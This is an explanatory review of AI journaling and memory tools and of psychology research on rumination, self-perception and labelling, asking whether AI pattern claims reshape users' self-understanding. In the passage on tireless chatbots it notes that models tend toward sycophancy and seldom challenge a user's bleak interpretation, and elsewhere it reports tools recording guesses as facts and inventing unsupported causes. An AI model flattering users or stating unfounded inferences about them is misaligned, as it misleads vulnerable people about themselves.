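# Can AI tools that mirror people's self-reports change how they understand themselves?

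## What AI reflection tools do with what people tell them

An AI reflection tool takes in a person's accounts of themselves and returns questions, summaries or interpretations. Some are dedicated journaling apps, and others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people also talk to about their lives and that store information from earlier conversations. Both run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text and can reply fluently to almost any message. Unlike a paper diary, these tools respond to what a person tells them, and the response often includes a pattern claim, which is a statement that something recurs in the person's life or character, such as "you withdraw when criticised".

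Software that keeps showing people their bad moods could make them ruminate, watch their symptoms more closely, or settle on one fixed story about who they are. The hope is that it will make these problems less likely, but trials have only begun to show which happens. Much may depend on how the software processes an entry before replying.

### Tools now in use

Rosebud is a typical dedicated journal. A user types or speaks an entry, and the app asks follow-up questions and keeps a long-term memory of earlier entries. It also produces a weekly report with mood trends, recurring themes, a "Cast of Characters" drawn from the people in the entries, and up to five insights. Anyone who writes more than 1,500 words in a week can get a longer analysis.

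*The 6 Best AI Journaling Apps for Mental Wellness (2026)* (Bader, 2026) compares Rosebud with five rivals. Bader runs Rosebud and ranks it first, but concedes that research on journaling with AI is at an early stage. Some of the apps search old entries when the user asks a question, while others write reports unasked or carry a memory into each new conversation. Bader sees it as an advantage that reports and carried memory find patterns for the user. These features also let the software choose which pattern deserves attention.

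ChatGPT can serve as a journal, though it was not built as one. When memory is on, it can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users in the United States can also add a health feature. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, it reads medical records and the data Apple Health collects from phones and wearables, and it can send an update when it detects a new health trend. Google released a comparable tool, Health Coach, worldwide in May 2026. It combines sleep and fitness measurements with location, weather, menstrual-cycle tracking and whatever the user mentions in conversation.

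Academic research has concentrated on other systems. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies of LLM tools for tracking or reflecting on emotion, 38 of them published in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Thirteen tools supported journaling and nine were chatbots; the rest included coaching programs, smart mirrors, robots and virtual reality. Sixty percent of the tools accepted only text. Twenty-seven studies had 25 or fewer participants, and 17 lasted less than a week. Participants were mostly young, and 32 studies recruited from the general population without targeting people in distress. Only three studies evaluated an existing tool, so this literature contains almost nothing on the products people pay for.

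### From an entry to a stored memory

Suppose a woman writes one evening that her manager criticised her report in detail during a meeting and that she then skipped a friend's dinner. Her entry is already selective. She leaves out the lunch she enjoyed, and her tiredness affects how she remembers the meeting.

The wording of a prompt also affects what people write. *Not All Nudges Land* (Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal, 2026) reanalysed 369 entries from MindScape, a research journaling app that twenty students used in an eight-week study. MindScape built its prompts from phone data on sleep, movement, phone use and social contact. When a prompt named a behaviour and invited a goal, about half of the entries contained an intention to change something, compared with 9% after open-ended prompts. An LLM classified the entries and agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 70% of the time, but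 the difference is probably too large for classification errors to explain. People can be expected to write plans when a prompt invites them, so software would be wrong to treat those entries as a sign of what the students would have been thinking about without the prompt. MindScape also spread its prompts across topics according to which sensor data it had, so the available data partly determined what the students wrote about.

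The tool then stores the entry, usually after converting anything that isn't text into text. A speech transcript drops the pauses and the tremor in a voice. Liu and colleagues point out that if software misreads sensor data about where a student was or what she was doing, the mistake goes into the prompt and the model bases its response on it.

Then the tool selects what to keep for later. Rosebud describes this step as taking note of "the important stuff". For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, who obtained their chat histories under the GDPR, the European data-protection law, and donated them for research. The histories held 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", and found an explicit request behind 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT created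 the other 96% without being asked, or at least without a request that the keyword search could detect.

Much of what ChatGPT stored was intimate. Dash and colleagues used another LLM to sort the entries and checked samples by hand. They found personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names and economic circumstances, in 28% of entries. Seven percent of entries held data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health, and 35 of the 65 people had at least one such entry. Psychological content appeared in 52% of all entries; one recorded a user's fear of failure over career decisions. Within this psychological group, 73% of entries recorded desires and only 14% emotions, so the memory favored lasting goals over passing moods. This helps an assistant with later requests, but it biases the picture of the user, because a person who asks for help once can be recorded as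 having a lasting goal. After one user asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet.

On average, 84% of the words in a ChatGPT memory entry also appeared in the user's history, but only 47% appeared in the message that triggered the entry. Word overlap is a weak test of whether entries are faithful, because a sentence can reuse someone's words and still misstate them, and the "history" here included ChatGPT's own earlier memory entries. In a more informative test, an LLM judge rated 77% of entries as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose only because the judge did not have access to files that users had uploaded. Still, with about 32 entries per person, the 9% rated weakly supported or unsupported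 comes to roughly three doubtful entries each. For example, after one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably right but is a guess recorded as a fact.

These figures come from an older system, in which ChatGPT kept a list of separate notes. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes its replacement, a background process that draws on many conversations and keeps rewriting a summary of the user. For example, a trip planned for July later becomes a trip taken in July. This should reduce outdated notes, but it may also move the memory further from the user's own words, since one line of the summary can now condense many chats. OpenAI reports testing how well the system recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. None of these tests checks whether it describes a user's character accurately.

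### An accurate summary of an unrepresentative record

Even a tool that stored every word and summarised without error could mislead, because people do not write on a random sample of days. For example, if 30 of 100 days are bad, and a person writes on 80% of the bad days and 20% of the good ones, the journal will have 24 entries from bad days and 14 from good days, so 63% of the entries come from bad days. The summary "Most of your entries this season describe a hard day" would be accurate, but "You have been having a hard time most days" would be false, because 70 of the 100 days were good.

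In general, if a share *b* of days is bad, and the person writes on a share *p* of bad days and a share *q* of good days, the share of entries that come from bad days is

*bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*).

The distortion depends on the ratio of *p* to *q*. If they are equal, the journal matches the person's life, even if they rarely write. If *q* is larger, the journal makes their life look happier than it is, as might happen if they record only holidays and successes.

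Later steps can multiply the bias. Suppose the tool is twice as likely to save a note from a bad-day entry as from a good-day one because it treats distress as important. Bad days then supply 77% of the notes. A change in writing habits can also look like a change in mood. If the same person gets busy and writes on only 10% of good days, the bad-day share of entries again rises to 77%, and a mood chart built on the entries slopes downward although nothing in the person's life has got worse. Correcting this would require data about the days without entries, not more entries of the same sort. The tool could collect that data by, for example, asking for a mood rating at random times.

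### From a summary to a pattern claim, and back

A pattern claim goes beyond a summary because it says what is typical of the person, and often why. Both additions can go wrong.

Schneier's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduces a profile that the software developer Simon Willison extracted from ChatGPT in 2025, when it used an earlier version of its memory. One line described Willison as an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans, based on a run of conversations about pelicans, some of them jokes and fictional scenarios. Willison commented that he had other interests too. ChatGPT had inferred a trait from how often a topic came up. That was harmless here, but the same inference from a few months of messages about a divorce could produce "anxious about relationships".

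AI tools have even more trouble identifying causes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, asked three LLMs to explain unusual days in phone and wearable data from college students, and collected 14,922 explanations. Another LLM checked each explanation for 16 ways of going beyond the evidence. When the models had no special instructions, their explanations failed between two and three of these checks on average. The models mostly described the day correctly and almost never confused the order of events, but they added causes, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, that the data didn't establish.

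Extra data lowered the error rate in two of the three datasets but left it unchanged in the third, which included the students' own classes and deadlines. Zhu and colleagues think these details gave the models more material for plausible stories. Telling the models to stay within the evidence cut the average score by 37 to 42% but did not remove the problem. Even a cautious phrase such as "may reflect stress" introduces stress without evidence. The models were small, and the strongest current models may do better. Many of these days also may not have needed explaining. A day counted as unusual if activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average. If such measurements follow a bell curve, about one day in six falls that low through ordinary variation.

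A claim that someone has changed also depends on when they said each thing. Rosebud suggests that users ask the app whether they have been feeling more confident lately, but warns on the same help page that the app isn't very good at tracking time and recalls topics better than dates. An optional experimental setting is meant to improve this.

The tool then shows the user its claim, perhaps in a weekly report, during a chat, or in a yearly recap like the one OpenAI offers to users who have memory on and chat often enough. More context is lost at this step, because a short insight rarely includes the number of entries behind it or the days on which the person wrote nothing. OpenAI cautions that its memory summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Users can correct the summary, but the option "Don't mention this again" leaves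 the original material in place, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

Suppose the woman from the earlier example reads that she withdraws when criticised. A week later she stays home again, this time with a cold, and writes "withdrew again". The next summary can count this entry as fresh support for the claim, even though she took the word from the tool and the second entry depends on the first. Dash and colleagues saw a hint of something similar in ChatGPT. Entries overlapped more with a user's history once that history included memories from past conversations, which suggests that old memories may shape new ones. The loop can also work against the claim if she objects, remembers three dinners she went to after bad days at work, and writes about those. Or she might accept the tool's account of how the episode fits her life story, which is a form of narrative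 deference.

### What would count as help or harm

Helping people "know themselves better" can mean improving their self-knowledge, self-understanding or self-narrative. Self-knowledge means accurate beliefs about one's moods, habits and traits. Other people can sometimes check these beliefs, such as a woman's belief that she skipped three of her last nine dinners. Self-understanding is a grasp of how such facts fit together and why they occur, good enough for her to predict what would probably happen if her manager were kinder. A self-narrative is the story she tells about who she is and how she became that way. A tool could improve one of these and damage another. For example, it might count the missed dinners correctly but give the wrong reason for them, and leave her with a neat story of lifelong avoidance.

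Rumination is repetitive, passive thinking about one's distress, its causes and its consequences. Reflection, the hoped-for alternative, reaches a decision or a new view of the problem and then stops. To tell which a tool produces, researchers could randomly assign people to do the same journaling with or without AI replies, and measure rumination before, afterwards and some months later. Adding a group that did not write would let them measure the effect of writing itself. Without comparison groups, researchers could mistake ordinary recovery for an effect of the tool, because many people may start a journal at a low point. Only seven of the 45 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed compared separate groups.

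Symptom focus needs a different test, because someone who reports more headaches after a month of tracking may have more headaches or may just be noticing more of them. A useful test would compare people who record symptoms and receive claims about patterns in them with people who only record them. It would also include a measure that does not rely on self-report, such as sleep data from a wearable. If reported symptoms and worry rise while the outside measure stays flat, the tool has drawn attention to symptoms without improving anyone's knowledge of them. The tool has helped if reports match the outside measure more closely over time and people worry less about ordinary bad nights.

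A fixed narrative is the hardest of the three to detect, because people may repeat a tool's claim about a pattern in their lives simply because it was true. To test for one, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive one explanation of their entries, several competing explanations, or none. Weeks later, they could ask everyone to explain the same events again, then present evidence that fits the single explanation poorly. The tool would have done harm if people repeated the single explanation they had received and held to it despite that evidence. It would have helped if people could offer more than one explanation of their past and dropped any that no longer fit.

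## When thinking about oneself helps and when it becomes rumination

From 1987 onwards, the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema argued that people who feel low often make their mood worse by trying to work out why. According to her response styles theory, the course of a depressed mood depends partly on how the person responds to it. Rumination deepens and prolongs the mood, while distraction relieves it. Distraction means turning to something pleasant or neutral, such as a run or a film with friends. She thought people should use it to lift their mood first and then work on the problem.

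### Experiments that induce rumination

*Effects of Ruminative and Distracting Responses to Depressed Mood* (Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema, 1998) tested the theory on students who had scored either high or very low on a depression questionnaire. Some students in each group spent eight minutes thinking about 45 items such as "why you turned out this way" and "your current level of energy". The others thought about items such as "clouds forming in the sky". The ruminative items mentioned no bad feelings or personal faults, and judges who were not depressed rated the two lists as equally neutral. The table shows the average change in depressed mood on a nine-point scale, where a plus sign means mood got worse.

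| Experiment | Low mood, ruminated | Low mood, distracted | Not low, ruminated | Not low, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (72 students) | +0.86 | −0.95 | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| 2 (49 students) | +0.42 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| 3 (72 students) | +1.05 | −0.50 | +0.53 | −0.06 |

In every experiment, the difference in mood between ruminating and distraction was statistically significant among students in a low mood. It was never significant among the other students, but their moods shifted in the same directions by smaller amounts in two experiments, so rumination may not be entirely harmless in a neutral mood. Distraction improved low moods about as much as rumination worsened them. A tool that keeps someone thinking about a bad day could therefore do harm partly by taking up time in which they would otherwise have cheered up.

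Rumination also changed what the students remembered. When the researchers asked for two happy and two unhappy memories, independent judges rated even the happy memories of low-mood students who had ruminated as less positive than those of the other groups. In the third experiment, students rated how often 20 kinds of event happened to them, such as an argument with a friend or an unexpectedly good grade. Only the low-mood ruminators rated bad events as more frequent than good ones. Anyone who writes a journal entry in that state will probably give the software a more negative account than they would after a walk. This adds to the bias from writing mostly on bad days.

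Since the prompts were neutral, the negative content must have come from the students. Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) attribute it to mood, because sad people recall sad memories more easily, and without the sadness the same prompts might not lead to negative thoughts. Ciesla and Roberts (2007) discuss the possibility that rumination does damage by bringing a person's existing negative beliefs to mind more often. The 1998 experiments cannot separate these explanations, because students with high depression scores probably differ from others in their beliefs and experiences as well as their mood. The difference matters for an AI tool because if mood is responsible, a user could safely explore a painful topic on a good day, but if beliefs are responsible, someone with harsh beliefs about themselves might be at risk on any day.

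Nolen-Hoeksema originally emphasised that rumination prolongs depression, but the review *Rethinking Rumination* (2008) concluded that it predicts the onset of depression more consistently than its duration.

### Brooding, reflection and curiosity

The standard questionnaire for rumination has 22 items, and some, such as thinking about how sad you feel, come close to asking whether the person is depressed. In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) therefore considered whether rumination predicts depression only because the two questionnaires overlap. They removed 12 items and analysed the other ten in data from 1,130 Californian adults interviewed twice, a year apart.

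The ten items fell into two sets of five, brooding and reflection. The brooding items include thinking "Why do I always react this way?" and "Why can't I handle things better?" The reflection items include going away alone to think about why one feels this way, and writing down one's thoughts and analysing them. The second of these is almost the same as journaling, so people who take up an AI journal could score higher on reflection, and on rumination as a whole, only because they now keep a journal. Researchers who study these tools should report brooding separately.

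Brooding had a correlation of 0.44 with depression at the first interview and 0.37 with depression a year later, while the correlations for reflection were only 0.12 and 0.08. Treynor and colleagues then adjusted for how depressed people had been at the start and for the other kind of rumination. Brooding still predicted more depression a year later, while reflection predicted very slightly less. This possible benefit of reflection appeared only after the adjustment.

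Later evidence gives little reason to treat reflection as a remedy. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Intolerance of uncertainty fuels depressive symptoms through rumination*, cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which depression correlated at 0.61 with brooding and 0.41 with reflection. In their own two-month study of 321 adults, both helped explain why people who cannot bear uncertainty became more depressed, though brooding explained more. He and Gan (2025), in *The relationship between self-reflection and mental health*, pooled 39 studies with nearly 12,500 healthy adults, according to PsyPost's *Too much self-reflection is linked to anxiety and depression, not happiness*. People who reflected more scored worse on problems such as anxiety and depression, and no better on well-being. These correlations do not show that reflection causes distress, because distress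 also gives people more to reflect on. In Treynor and colleagues' data, depression at the first interview predicted more reflection a year later.

The distinction between brooding and reflection holds up moderately well over time. Californians' scores at the two interviews correlated at 0.62 for brooding and 0.60 for reflection. *A prospective investigation of rumination and executive control* found slightly higher stability in adolescents, at 0.68 and 0.66. But people who brooded more also tended to reflect more, with correlations of about 0.4. Reflection at the first interview did not predict brooding a year later once the researchers adjusted for earlier brooding and depression, so reflective people do not seem to gradually become brooders. However, yearly interviews cannot detect a change within a single evening, and Nolen-Hoeksema had warned that even trying to solve a problem can turn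 into a negative cycle.

People who felt they had little control over important events in their lives brooded more but did not reflect more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that feeling able to act may help keep self-examination from becoming brooding.

To explain why people who pay close attention to themselves tend to have both more self-knowledge and more distress, Paul Trapnell and Jennifer Campbell (1999) instead distinguished between people's motives for thinking about themselves. According to Watkins (2008), in *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought*, they called it rumination when the motive was threats, losses or injustices, and reflection when it was curiosity. A typical reflection item is "I love analyzing why I do things", while a rumination item is about whether it is hard to shut off thoughts about oneself. Treynor and colleagues' questions cover only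 what people do when they feel down, but a curious person might enjoy asking "why" on an ordinary day and stop when something more interesting comes along.

### Asking why and asking how

Watkins reviewed research on many kinds of repetitive thought, including worry, planning and coming to terms with trauma. He concluded that whether it helps depends on whether the thoughts are positive or negative, on the person's state and circumstances, and on how abstract the thinking is. Abstract thinking deals with causes, meanings and general traits ("I am lazy"), while concrete thinking deals with the details of a particular situation ("I was tired on Tuesday").

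Watkins explains the difference with control theory, according to which people keep returning to a problem as long as there is a gap between how things are and how they want them to be. "Why can't I take criticism?" is hard to answer in a way that closes the gap, and any answer is likely to be a judgment of the whole person. Asking "What exactly did my manager object to, and what could I ask her tomorrow?" can lead to a next step, after which the person can stop thinking about the problem.

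Watkins and Moberly (2009), in *Concreteness training reduces dysphoria*, tested whether practice at concrete thinking reduces depression. They recruited 39 people who had shown at least mild symptoms on two tests a week apart. Everyone learned muscle relaxation and practised it seven times at home. About half also did concreteness training, in which they imagined good and bad events through their own eyes, moment by moment. Depression scores fell by about 11 points on a 63-point scale with both kinds of training and by about 7 points with relaxation alone. Rumination also fell further with concreteness training, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. The first session lasted about 70 minutes with concreteness training and 20 without it, so extra time and attention may account for some of the benefit.

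In *Guided self-help concreteness training as an intervention for major depression*, Watkins, Taylor and colleagues (2011) compared two more closely matched treatments, relaxation and concreteness training. They randomly assigned 121 patients, most with major depression, to usual care alone or with one of these treatments. In concreteness training, patients chose a recent upsetting event, noticed its specific details, traced how it had unfolded and decided what to do next. They had one long session and up to three phone calls, with daily practice for at least six weeks.

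After eight weeks, patients given concreteness training scored 4.3 points better on an interview measure of depression than those given usual care alone (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.3). Their advantage over patients given relaxation was 2.0 points (−1.1 to 5.1), which could be chance. At three months, the interview measure no longer showed a clear advantage over usual care, although patients' own questionnaires still did. Concreteness training reduced rumination more than relaxation did. This is fairly good evidence that people can learn to ruminate less, but the trial doesn't show whether ruminating less is what relieved their depression. Patients also practised planning, so the benefit may have come as much from deciding what to do as from remembering details. The protocol *Does an app designed to reduce repetitive negative thinking decrease depression* describes a trial of concreteness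 training by itself in a phone app for young people.

Other experiments complicate Watkins's account. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (Moran and Eyal, 2022) pooled 98 results on abstract thinking and found that it slightly weakened basic emotions such as anger, by 0.2 standard deviations. It appeared to strengthen self-conscious emotions such as shame, but that result could have been due to chance. Abstract thinking may therefore offer slight relief in the moment. Watkins's worry concerns people who return to the same abstract question for weeks, which a single laboratory task cannot reproduce.

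### Stepping back from the experience

Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk proposed that people can think about painful events safely if they do so from a distance. The review *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* describes several ways to gain that distance: picturing the scene as an outside observer would, referring to oneself in the third person, or looking back from an imagined future. In Kross and Ayduk's theory, people who relive an event through their own eyes mostly recount what happened and how it felt. Distance should help them reconstrue the event, or see it in a new way.

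Psychological distance seems to weaken emotion. Moran and Eyal pooled 230 results and found that it reduced emotion by an average of 0.52 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.64 for basic emotions but only 0.29 for self-conscious ones, which matter more to someone brooding over a failure. In another meta-analysis, Küçüktaş and St. Jacques (2024) found that emotion fell when people moved from their own viewpoint to an observer's, but moving the other way made no clear difference.

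The evidence that distance produces new understanding is weaker. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, an experiment with about 380 people, distanced participants felt further from a negative event but did not reinterpret it more than immersed participants did. They also recounted it slightly more, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes*, a small laboratory study, participants changed their pronouns as instructed but did not report a more distant perspective, and their positive feelings did not change measurably. A tool that only rewrites "I" as "she" may not change how a person sees an event.

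Self-distancing also conflicts with concreteness training, in which Watkins and Moberly told people to see events through their own eyes. Some psychologists hold that distance makes thinking more abstract. If so, self-distancing could encourage the abstract thinking that Watkins warns against. A large multi-lab replication failed to find this effect of distance, although the reply *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* cites other studies that support it. People may be able to combine the two methods by describing particular events in detail as an observer would. The experiments on distance mostly measured emotion over minutes, while the concreteness trials measured depression over weeks, so their results do not show which method is better for a daily journal.

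### Talking it over with a partner that never tires

People also ruminate together. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose used the term co-rumination for friends repeatedly discussing the same problems, speculating about them and dwelling on bad feelings. Young people who did this more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. When Rose and two colleagues later followed 813 pupils for six months, co-rumination predicted closer friendships for both sexes, but rising depression and anxiety only for girls. Because these conversations bring friends closer, they have a reason to continue even if it makes one of them feel worse.

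Company may also protect people from the effects of rumination on mood. In *Rumination Versus Distraction*, the usual difference in mood between the standard rumination and distraction tasks disappeared when people did them in pairs. One short session cannot show what happens when two friends return to a problem every night. A chatbot also may not provide whatever aspect of human company removed the difference in mood.

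Reassurance-seeking is a related habit. A person asks whether a friend is angry with them or whether a headache is serious, gets a clear answer, and soon asks again. Clinicians who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety describe a loop in which the answer brings relief, the relief encourages the person to ask again, and the person never learns to tolerate the remaining doubt. People with depression who repeatedly seek reassurance can also wear out friends and partners, who may then pull away.

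Friends get tired, change the subject, disagree or go to bed, which can end a round of co-rumination or leave a request for reassurance unanswered. An AI tool is available at three in the morning and can respond to the twentieth version of a question as warmly as to the first. Many tools, including Rosebud, also end a reply with a new question, which invites the user to continue. AI models tend to agree with users, a tendency called sycophancy, which makes them less likely to challenge a bleak interpretation.

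A chatbot's tirelessness could also be useful, because people who turn to it repeatedly on their worst evenings may put less strain on their friends and others around them. Software with a memory could also tell a user that they have asked the same question five times this week, which a friend might find awkward to do.

### Predictions for AI reflection tools

The table turns this research into predictions for the woman whose manager criticised her report. None of them is a finding about AI tools.

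| Feature | Should raise brooding | Should lower brooding |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Last week your manager upset you. How do you feel about it now?" | "What would you like to write about today?" |
| Question | "Why does criticism affect you so much?" | "What did she say, and what could you ask her tomorrow?" |
| Summary | "You withdraw when criticised." | "You skipped one dinner after a hard meeting and went to another." |
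| Timing | Probing questions straight after an upsetting event | A break first, and questions the next day |
| Ending | A new question after every reply | A stop once she has chosen a next step |
| Repeated request for reassurance | Fresh reassurance each time | A reminder of the earlier answer and help with living with the doubt |

Even a short writing prompt can start people brooding. Whiteman and Mangels (2020), in *State and Trait Rumination Effects on Overt Attention to Reminders of Errors*, asked female students without serious depression to write for a few minutes about either an unresolved academic worry or an ordinary school day. The first group's texts consisted mostly of brooding, and the second group's contained no rumination. In a quiz afterwards, there was some evidence that women who had written about a worry initially looked longer at their own wrong answers. Those who had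 described an ordinary day looked longer at the right ones.

To test the prediction about questions, researchers could randomly assign users to "why" or "how" prompts and ask about brooding an hour later and again the next day. "Why" prompts should do more harm when users start in a low mood, and little or none when they are just curious. If low-mood users brood no more after "why" prompts than after "how" prompts, Watkins's account does not apply to this kind of journaling.

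An AI tool's opening prompt could have a stronger effect if the tool remembers the user's own worries and brings them up. In *Development and validation of experimental induction tasks for worry and rumination*, a personalised task raised rumination by 2.25 standard deviations above a resting level. That is a very large effect, but the task was designed to make people ruminate, so a passing reminder from an app should have a much smaller one. Users who arrive in a neutral mood will probably brood more if the tool begins with an old, unresolved problem than if they choose the topic.

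When a summary describes episodes as traits, users in a low mood will probably overestimate how often those episodes happen. Researchers could test this by asking users, for example, how many dinners they had skipped and comparing the answers with their calendars. Asking users "Does this sound right to you?" would be a poor safeguard, because a user who has been ruminating will easily remember examples that fit the summary.

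UMaine's *Distraction From Negative Feelings Linked to Improved Problem Solving* reports that K. Lira Yoon and Jutta Joormann used a film clip to put participants in a low mood. People who distracted themselves straight away were later better at solving problems, whether they then ruminated or continued with distraction. A tool that suggested a walk and returned to the subject the next day should therefore produce less brooding and better plans than one that asked probing questions at once. This would not apply to someone in danger, who needs help immediately.

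Unlimited reassurance should lower users' worry within minutes but make them return to the same question more often over the following weeks. Usage logs already record these returns, so a company could compare unlimited reassurance with a version that refers back to its earlier answer. The difference should be largest among people who brood a lot and feel they have little control over their lives.

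## How a stated account of oneself can become a belief about oneself

Someone who writes "I avoid conflict" in a journal may believe it more firmly afterwards because she has written it. One explanation is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. It holds that people learn what they think and feel partly as an outsider would, by observing their behavior and its circumstances. A man who notices that he has turned down three invitations may conclude that he is unsociable. Writing is also a behavior, so the journal writer may take her own entry as evidence that she avoids conflict.

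Bem thought this happens only to the extent that a person's inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Greenwald, 1975). People can feel a toothache directly, but they often write in journals about things that introspection cannot settle, such as whether they are emotionally cold or have really forgiven a parent. Greenwald also points out that self-perception theory predicts less change when people have their original attitude in mind. The rival theory, cognitive dissonance, predicts more, because it holds that people change their minds to escape the discomfort of contradicting themselves. If Bem is right, users who first write down their own view should be less affected by anything a tool then gets them to say.

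### Writing, telling and remembering

The largest experiment in this area tested dissonance theory, but its results also bear on Bem's theory. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. One group spent up to five minutes writing arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually a rise in tuition fees, after being reminded that they were free to refuse. A second group was told to write the same kind of arguments, and a third suggested other topics for the university to look into. Everyone then rated the policy on four nine-point questions. Both groups that had argued for it averaged about 3.4, compared with 3.0 for the third group. The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation, so writing the arguments changed people's views slightly,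 and most still opposed the policy.

Reminding students that they could refuse made no difference, although dissonance theorists had long treated free choice as essential. This result is also a problem for Bem's theory. An onlooker learns little about a student's opinions from an essay her teacher told her to write, so students without the reminder should have changed their opinions less. Vaidis and colleagues also object that people who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who didn't, whereas self-perception theory involves no such conflict. But discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change either, since the writers who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to the policy. The simplest explanation left is that people persuade themselves when they think up arguments. If that also holds for self-descriptions, an account that a tool prompts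 may influence its writer as much as one she volunteers. However, Bem expected his theory to work best when people's opinions are unclear, and the experiment did not test this because students have clear opinions about paying more.

People also adapt what they say to their listener, and then remember their own version. In 1978, E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes called this the "saying-is-believing" effect. Their participants read about a man whose behaviour could seem either adventurous or reckless, then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to suit the listener. When they later tried to recall the original text, their memories had the same slant, even after two weeks. The effect disappeared when participants expected to write a description but never did.

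Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, list several successful replications and show that the listener's response matters. In their first experiment, 65 students in Cologne described such a man to a listener who had to identify him from the description. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told them whether the listener had succeeded. Independent judges then rated how favourable the students' memories were, from −5 to +5. After a success, the average was +0.84 for students whose listener liked the man and −0.63 for those whose listener disliked him. After a failure, the averages were +0.16 and 0.00, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had written their slanted descriptions before they heard the result, so writing alone was not enough to bias their memories. In two further experiments, the bias depended on how much people trusted the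 listener's judgment of others.

These students were describing a stranger, and people remember far more about themselves. But an AI tool that replies warmly to nearly every entry gives its user the same sign of successful communication that the biased students received. She may also describe herself in a way she expects will get a sympathetic reply, and later remember the week as she told it.

### Giving reasons for a feeling

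The psychologist Timothy Wilson studied what happens when people explain why they feel as they do. He argued that they often cannot tell what causes their feelings, so they list reasons that come easily to mind and sound plausible, and then adopt the attitude those reasons imply.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous. About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student could then take a poster home. Of the students who gave reasons, 14 of 22 (64%) chose a painting, compared with 20 of 21 (95%) of the others. The researchers phoned the students about 25 days later and reached 40 of them. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied,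 judging by whether they had kept and hung the poster, how much they liked it and what price they would accept for it. Both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them, so the difference arose later. Wilson and colleagues think the students' original tastes had returned.

In a better-known earlier experiment, reported in *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams. The ratings correlated with those of experts at 0.55 when students gave no reasons, but at only 0.11 when they did, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. A serious objection, also raised in the article, is that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the tastes. In an initial version, five people explained each reaction straight after tasting and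 agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to settle the matter.

Wilson's group found similar effects with college courses, but that evidence is less secure than the evidence from the large replication of the essay experiment. The best-known failed replications in this field tested a different claim, that people make better decisions when distracted. Giving reasons also seems to affect some people more than others. In another of the group's studies, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after giving reasons, but well-informed people did not.

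This research suggests that "why" questions carry a risk separate from rumination, because even a cheerful person can give a mistaken reason. In the poster experiment, the effect apparently wore off once the students stopped thinking about their reasons, but an AI tool with a memory can keep bringing up a user's reasons. If a user once said she was unhappy in her relationship "because we never talk", the tool might repeat that explanation for months, even if it was only the easiest to put into words.

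### Labels that change the people they describe

Pattern claims often contain labels, such as "avoidant" or "anxious". The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995) that classifying people, unlike classifying quarks, can change what is being classified. People learn what others expect of someone with their label, and may come to see themselves differently and change how they behave. Experts then have to revise the classification to fit the people it has changed.

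One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. Doctors had recorded few cases before the 1970s, but then diagnosed large numbers in North America. Early patients typically had two or three personalities, and within about a decade the average was 17. Therapists learned to look for more personalities, while patients learned from therapists and television what the condition was like. This history fits a looping effect, but without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell from it how much of the increase came from the label and how much from suggestive therapy or better detection.

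Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews (2023) made a more testable proposal in *Are mental health awareness efforts contributing to the rise in reported mental health problems?* They accept that awareness campaigns help some people recognise disorders that had gone unnoticed, but their prevalence inflation hypothesis is that campaigns also lead others to interpret mild distress as a disorder. Some of these people may then see themselves as ill and avoid things that make them anxious, which can make the anxiety worse. As more people report problems, campaigners see a need for more awareness efforts, which repeat the process.

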